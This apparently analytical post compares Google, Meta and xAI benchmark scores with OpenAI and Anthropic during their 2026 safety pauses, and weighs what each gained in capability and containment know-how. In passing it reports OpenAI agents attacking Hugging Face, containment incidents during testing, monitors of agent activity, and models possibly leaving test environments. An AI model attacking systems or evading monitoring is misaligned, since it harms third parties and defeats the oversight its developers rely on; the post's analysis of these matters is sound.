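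An evaluator with access to Anthropic's training schedule could settle much of the dispute over the delay by confirming when the company had planned to start pretraining, when it actually started, and which safety targets it had met by then.

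## What rivals gained while OpenAI and Anthropic held back

Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI kept building models while OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training and testing between July and November 2026. If such pauses make developers lose ground, these three should have gained on the two that paused. Google gained very quickly but was behind both again by the end of November. Meta and xAI ended the period well behind.

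### From seventh place to first, then third

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine sets of tests into one score, weighting office work, coding, science and general knowledge equally. It tests new models within days of release, which suits a comparison over a few months. But it changes its tests often, and the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists eight versions for July to November. Scores from different versions can't be compared, so only scores in the same row of the table are comparable.

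| Date (version) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February (4.0) | 53, Opus 4.6 | 51, GPT-5.2 | 57, Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – |
| 4 September (4.2) | 1st, Fable 5.1 | 2nd, GPT-6 Astra | 7th | 3rd | 4th |
| 30 October (5.0) | 58, Opus 5.5 | 57, GPT-6 Astra | 59, Gemini 4 Carbon | 50, Muse Wonder Full | 35, Grok 4.7 |
| 29 November (5.0.1) | 64.8, Fable 5.2 | 62.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | 61.5, Gemini 4 Neon | 49.9, Muse Wonder Full | no newer model |

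The February scores come from The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and the September ranking comes from an announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026). The October scores come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, and the November scores come from LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which copies the index daily.

Google led the index in February, before the summer's pauses, but by early September it had fallen to seventh, behind its American rivals and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. It had been releasing small, fast Flash models while its flagship was "still nowhere to be seen" (Fortune, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026). Gemini 4 then arrived in stages, starting with Argon on 30 September. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Google was back among the top three laboratories.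 Carbon took first place on 28 October and held it for 12 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

Google's next model, Neon, came out on 18 November, and some reports presented it as a victory over Anthropic. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* gave it 61 points against 59 for Claude Opus 5.5. LLMBase lists the scores as 61.5 and 59.1, so Neon's may also appear as 62. But Opus 5.5 was no longer Anthropic's best model. Fable 5.2 had scored more than three points higher than Neon nine days earlier, and GPT-6.2 Astra had narrowly beaten Neon the day before. In May, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) had described work with tools as a historical weakness of Google's models. In a November headline, Artificial Analysis credited Neon with only "a small Intelligence gain" over Carbon, at a lower cost.

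The order also depends on what the tests measure. Carbon came first in four of the nine sets of tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), but it trailed Opus 5.5 at programming. Even on Google's own test of Android programming, Carbon scored 23.3% and Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 5.5 scored 40%, according to Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, though their margins of error overlap.

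### Why Google caught up

Google decided to train Gemini 4 before its rivals' pauses could have influenced it. In July its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the next generation would need much larger base models and that Google was already training Gemini 4, according to 9to5Google. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's training pauses came later.

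The size of Google's jump is also partly due to its starting point. On version 5.0 of the index, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 31 and Carbon scored 59. Flash is a small model and Carbon is a new-generation flagship, so the comparison overstates how much Google improved in those two months. Most of the 28-point difference would probably have appeared whatever OpenAI and Anthropic had done.

Google may also have found ways to speed up its research. Fortune reports that Google credited part of the progress in Gemini 3.8 Flash to long-running AI agents that "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". Anthropic and OpenAI also use AI in their research, so doing so may have helped Google keep pace with them more than overtake them.

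OpenAI's and Anthropic's restraint could still have made a small difference. Based on Google's past releases, 9to5Google had expected Gemini 4 in November or December, but the first version came out earlier. Nobody outside Google knows whether the company hurried because its rivals were holding back or the model was simply ready.

Google more likely benefited from OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The original Astra scores 57 and GPT-6.2 Astra 62.2, so a model halfway between them would have scored about 59.6, roughly level with Carbon. Google might then have shared first place or missed it. Having first place to itself would be a gain in reputation for Google, and perhaps in sales, but not evidence that OpenAI had become less capable.

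### The rivals that did not gain

Meta and xAI were under no general pause in training either. In early September they held third and fourth place. Meta's strongest model, Muse Wonder Full, appeared on 12 October, about nine points behind Opus 5.5 on the current version of the index. By 29 November, Meta had released nothing stronger and was 15 points behind Fable 5.2.

xAI, which Artificial Analysis lists as SpaceXAI, did worse. Grok 4.7 scored 35 in October, 22 points below the original Astra and 11 below the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of its fall since early September must come from the new tests introduced after that, because Grok 4.7 remained ahead of many competitors at office work.

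Lags are easier to compare with a pause when measured in days. On 29 November, 20 days had passed since Anthropic first beat the best models of OpenAI and Google. Meta's best model had been behind for at least 87 days, counting from the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. After two pauses totalling 25 days, OpenAI was evidently still much closer to the front than Meta, which had made neither pause.

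This small comparison can't isolate the effect of pausing, because the companies also differ in staff, chips and strategy. But it shows that those differences were larger than any that a few weeks of restraint could produce.

### Six weeks in index points

Epoch AI's index, which suits longer comparisons, has been rising by about 14 to 16 points a year. At that pace, six weeks of progress amounts to 1.6 to 1.8 points. Scores have margins of error of several points, so a developer could lose six weeks without a visible effect on its score. A five-point gap would correspond to a delay of 16 to 19 weeks.

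The Artificial Analysis index moved faster that autumn. On the current version, the best score rose from 57 for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to 60.1 for Carbon on 28 October. At that rate, six weeks is worth about 2.4 points. If the calculation runs to Fable 5.2 on 9 November instead, the figure doubles to 4.9, because one release added so much. Other changes can move a score by similar amounts:

| Change | Effect on the index |
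|---|---|
| New automatic graders in August | under 1 point for most models, 2.7 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 |
| Regrading of one physics test in November | 0.7 points for Carbon |
| Running Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting instead of the next one down | 2.6 points |
| New tests in September and October | Fable 5.1 went from ahead of GPT-6 Astra to 7 points behind |
| Six weeks of progress at the frontier | 2.4 to 4.9 points |

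Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the effect of the new graders. The physics test figure comes from comparing the latest scores with LLMBase's earlier copy, which listed Carbon at 59.4.

The switch to new tests is the most troubling of these changes for measuring a pause. Neither Fable 5.1 nor GPT-6 Astra had changed, yet the new tests reversed their order and moved them further apart than six weeks of progress would have. A chart that joined the September and October scores would show Anthropic losing a lot of ground while it was restricting its work.

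OpenAI's training pauses totaled 25 days, which at the autumn's pace corresponds to a gain of between 1.4 and 2.9 points. OpenAI was 2.6 points behind Anthropic at the end of November, so the pauses could account for about half the gap or all of it. They could also account for none of it, since Anthropic had paused some of its own training. The gap shrinks to 1.6 points if both companies' models run at the "high" setting.

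First place also changed hands too often to reveal much, since a company's rank depends heavily on the day someone checks it. On current scores, it passed from OpenAI to Anthropic on 22 September, to Google on 28 October and back to Anthropic on 9 November.

### When a training delay would become visible

OpenAI's September pause barely affected its releases while it lasted. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models on 20 September and released GPT-6 Sol two days later. On 29 September, still during the pause, it replaced that model with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores 54.7 on the index, compared with 44.1 for GPT-6 Sol. Anyone following only the index would have thought OpenAI was speeding up. The company had presumably finished most of the work on both models before the pause.

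A pause in reinforcement learning should affect a model's scores fairly soon, because this stage comes late in development. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after it resumed training on 1 October, so the November scores may already reflect the September pause. The scores do not measure how much better the model would have been without the pause, or how much earlier it might have been released.

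Delays to pretraining take longer to affect releases. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge ends on 30 April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, and OpenAI released it 18 weeks later. That gap is only a rough guide to how long the later stages take, because a developer can start training before it finishes collecting its data, or some time after. If Anthropic's next base model takes about as long, a run begun in November would have led to a release around March 2027. Moving the start to January pushes the release towards late April or May.

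Even then the delay could be hard to see, because Anthropic could fill the gap in its releases for a while. It had several finished but unreleased models, and it can keep improving its existing base model with reinforcement learning.

### Who gained from Anthropic's slower quarter

The competition looks different when measured by revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second. Almost half of its revenue over the previous 12 months came from the third quarter. Zvi still thinks Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

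Google's new models can't explain the slowdown, because Google announced Argon on the quarter's last day. OpenAI is more likely to have benefited, because it released Astra at the start of September. But OpenAI had paused training in August, and it stopped again before the quarter ended. If Anthropic lost customers to OpenAI, they went to another company that was holding back, so the loss is poor evidence that pausing drives customers to less cautious developers. Calculating market shares would require matching quarterly figures for OpenAI's and Google's AI models.

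Google also earns money from Anthropic's growth. Zvi quotes a newspaper report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing contracts, which it must pay for whether or not it uses the computers. Even if Anthropic left rented chips idle during a pause, Google could spend those payments on its own models. This is one of the few ways a pause could directly finance a rival, although Anthropic would owe the same money if it never paused.

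### Google and Meta held back releases too

Google limited access to Argon at first. It then offered Carbon to people defending computer systems against hackers, through a programme called Fairwind, and planned to widen access later. Tom's Hardware compares this to Anthropic's handling of Mythos and reports that Google worked with the US government on tests before the release. Google sold Neon to ordinary subscribers from the start, but planned to restrict a cybersecurity version to vetted defenders.

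Meta also showed some restraint. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Zvi wrote after Anthropic's October filing that Muse Wonder and Argon were still in evaluation periods.

Google and Meta withheld finished models while apparently continuing to train, as Anthropic had done with Mythos. They are therefore not clear examples of developers that carried on as normal, but their restraint probably did little to reduce their capabilities.

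Holding back releases also did little for containment. The most serious incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing, so a slower release would not have prevented them. Government tests before release can show that a model is good at hacking, but they come too late to contain it during training.

### Did continuing teach them more about containment?

Google clearly had opportunities to learn from the long-running agents that helped refine Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers need to monitor such agents because they work on the company's own models. Shunyu Yao, a Google DeepMind researcher, called Gemini 3.8 Flash "one giant leap for RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Fortune adds that laboratories using AI in this way usually keep considerable human oversight.

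But OpenAI and Anthropic had similar opportunities to learn. They kept access to their newest models during most of their pauses, and Anthropic finished three more models between July and October. By late November the best models from the three companies were within 3.3 points of each other. Google's exposure to frontier systems was about the same as theirs, apart from a few extra weeks of training runs, and OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile moved staff to safety work. If know-how comes from effort multiplied by exposure, Google probably gained no large advantage in containment by continuing, and may have learned less.

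Meta and xAI probably learned even less, because their weaker models would find fewer of the faults that stronger ones exploit. They could make up some of the difference by reading what OpenAI published about its failures.

Most of the evidence needed to check this reasoning is missing. Outsiders have an estimate of how much agent activity OpenAI's monitors could cover in the summer, and an account of how those monitors performed in September. Google, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published anything comparable. According to Republic World, Google says Neon has the lowest rate of lies the company has recorded in internal testing. An honest model would be easier to supervise, but outsiders can't check Google's claim, and a low rate of lies does not show what would happen if the model tried to leave its test environment.

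All three companies have published safety frameworks promising how they will handle dangerous capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute gave both Meta and xAI a D in December 2025, which suggests that their safety practices were weak. Those grades predate the models compared here.

Counts of disclosed incidents are not enough to show which companies contain their models best. A developer with few known incidents may contain its models well, or it may have looked less carefully or published less. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that paused, were both slow to notice their own incidents, and they have the worst public records partly because they investigated and reported what they found.

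Public capability tests come close to measuring whether models stay within set limits. In a set of office tasks that makes up 5% of the Artificial Analysis index, a model gets no credit for a task if it changes anything it was supposed to leave alone. If Artificial Analysis published how often each company's models do this, readers could compare all five developers on the same tasks. Those rates would measure the models' behaviour, but not the strength of the safeguards that contain them. To compare the safeguards, evaluators would have to examine Google's, Meta's and xAI's internal monitoring as METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's.
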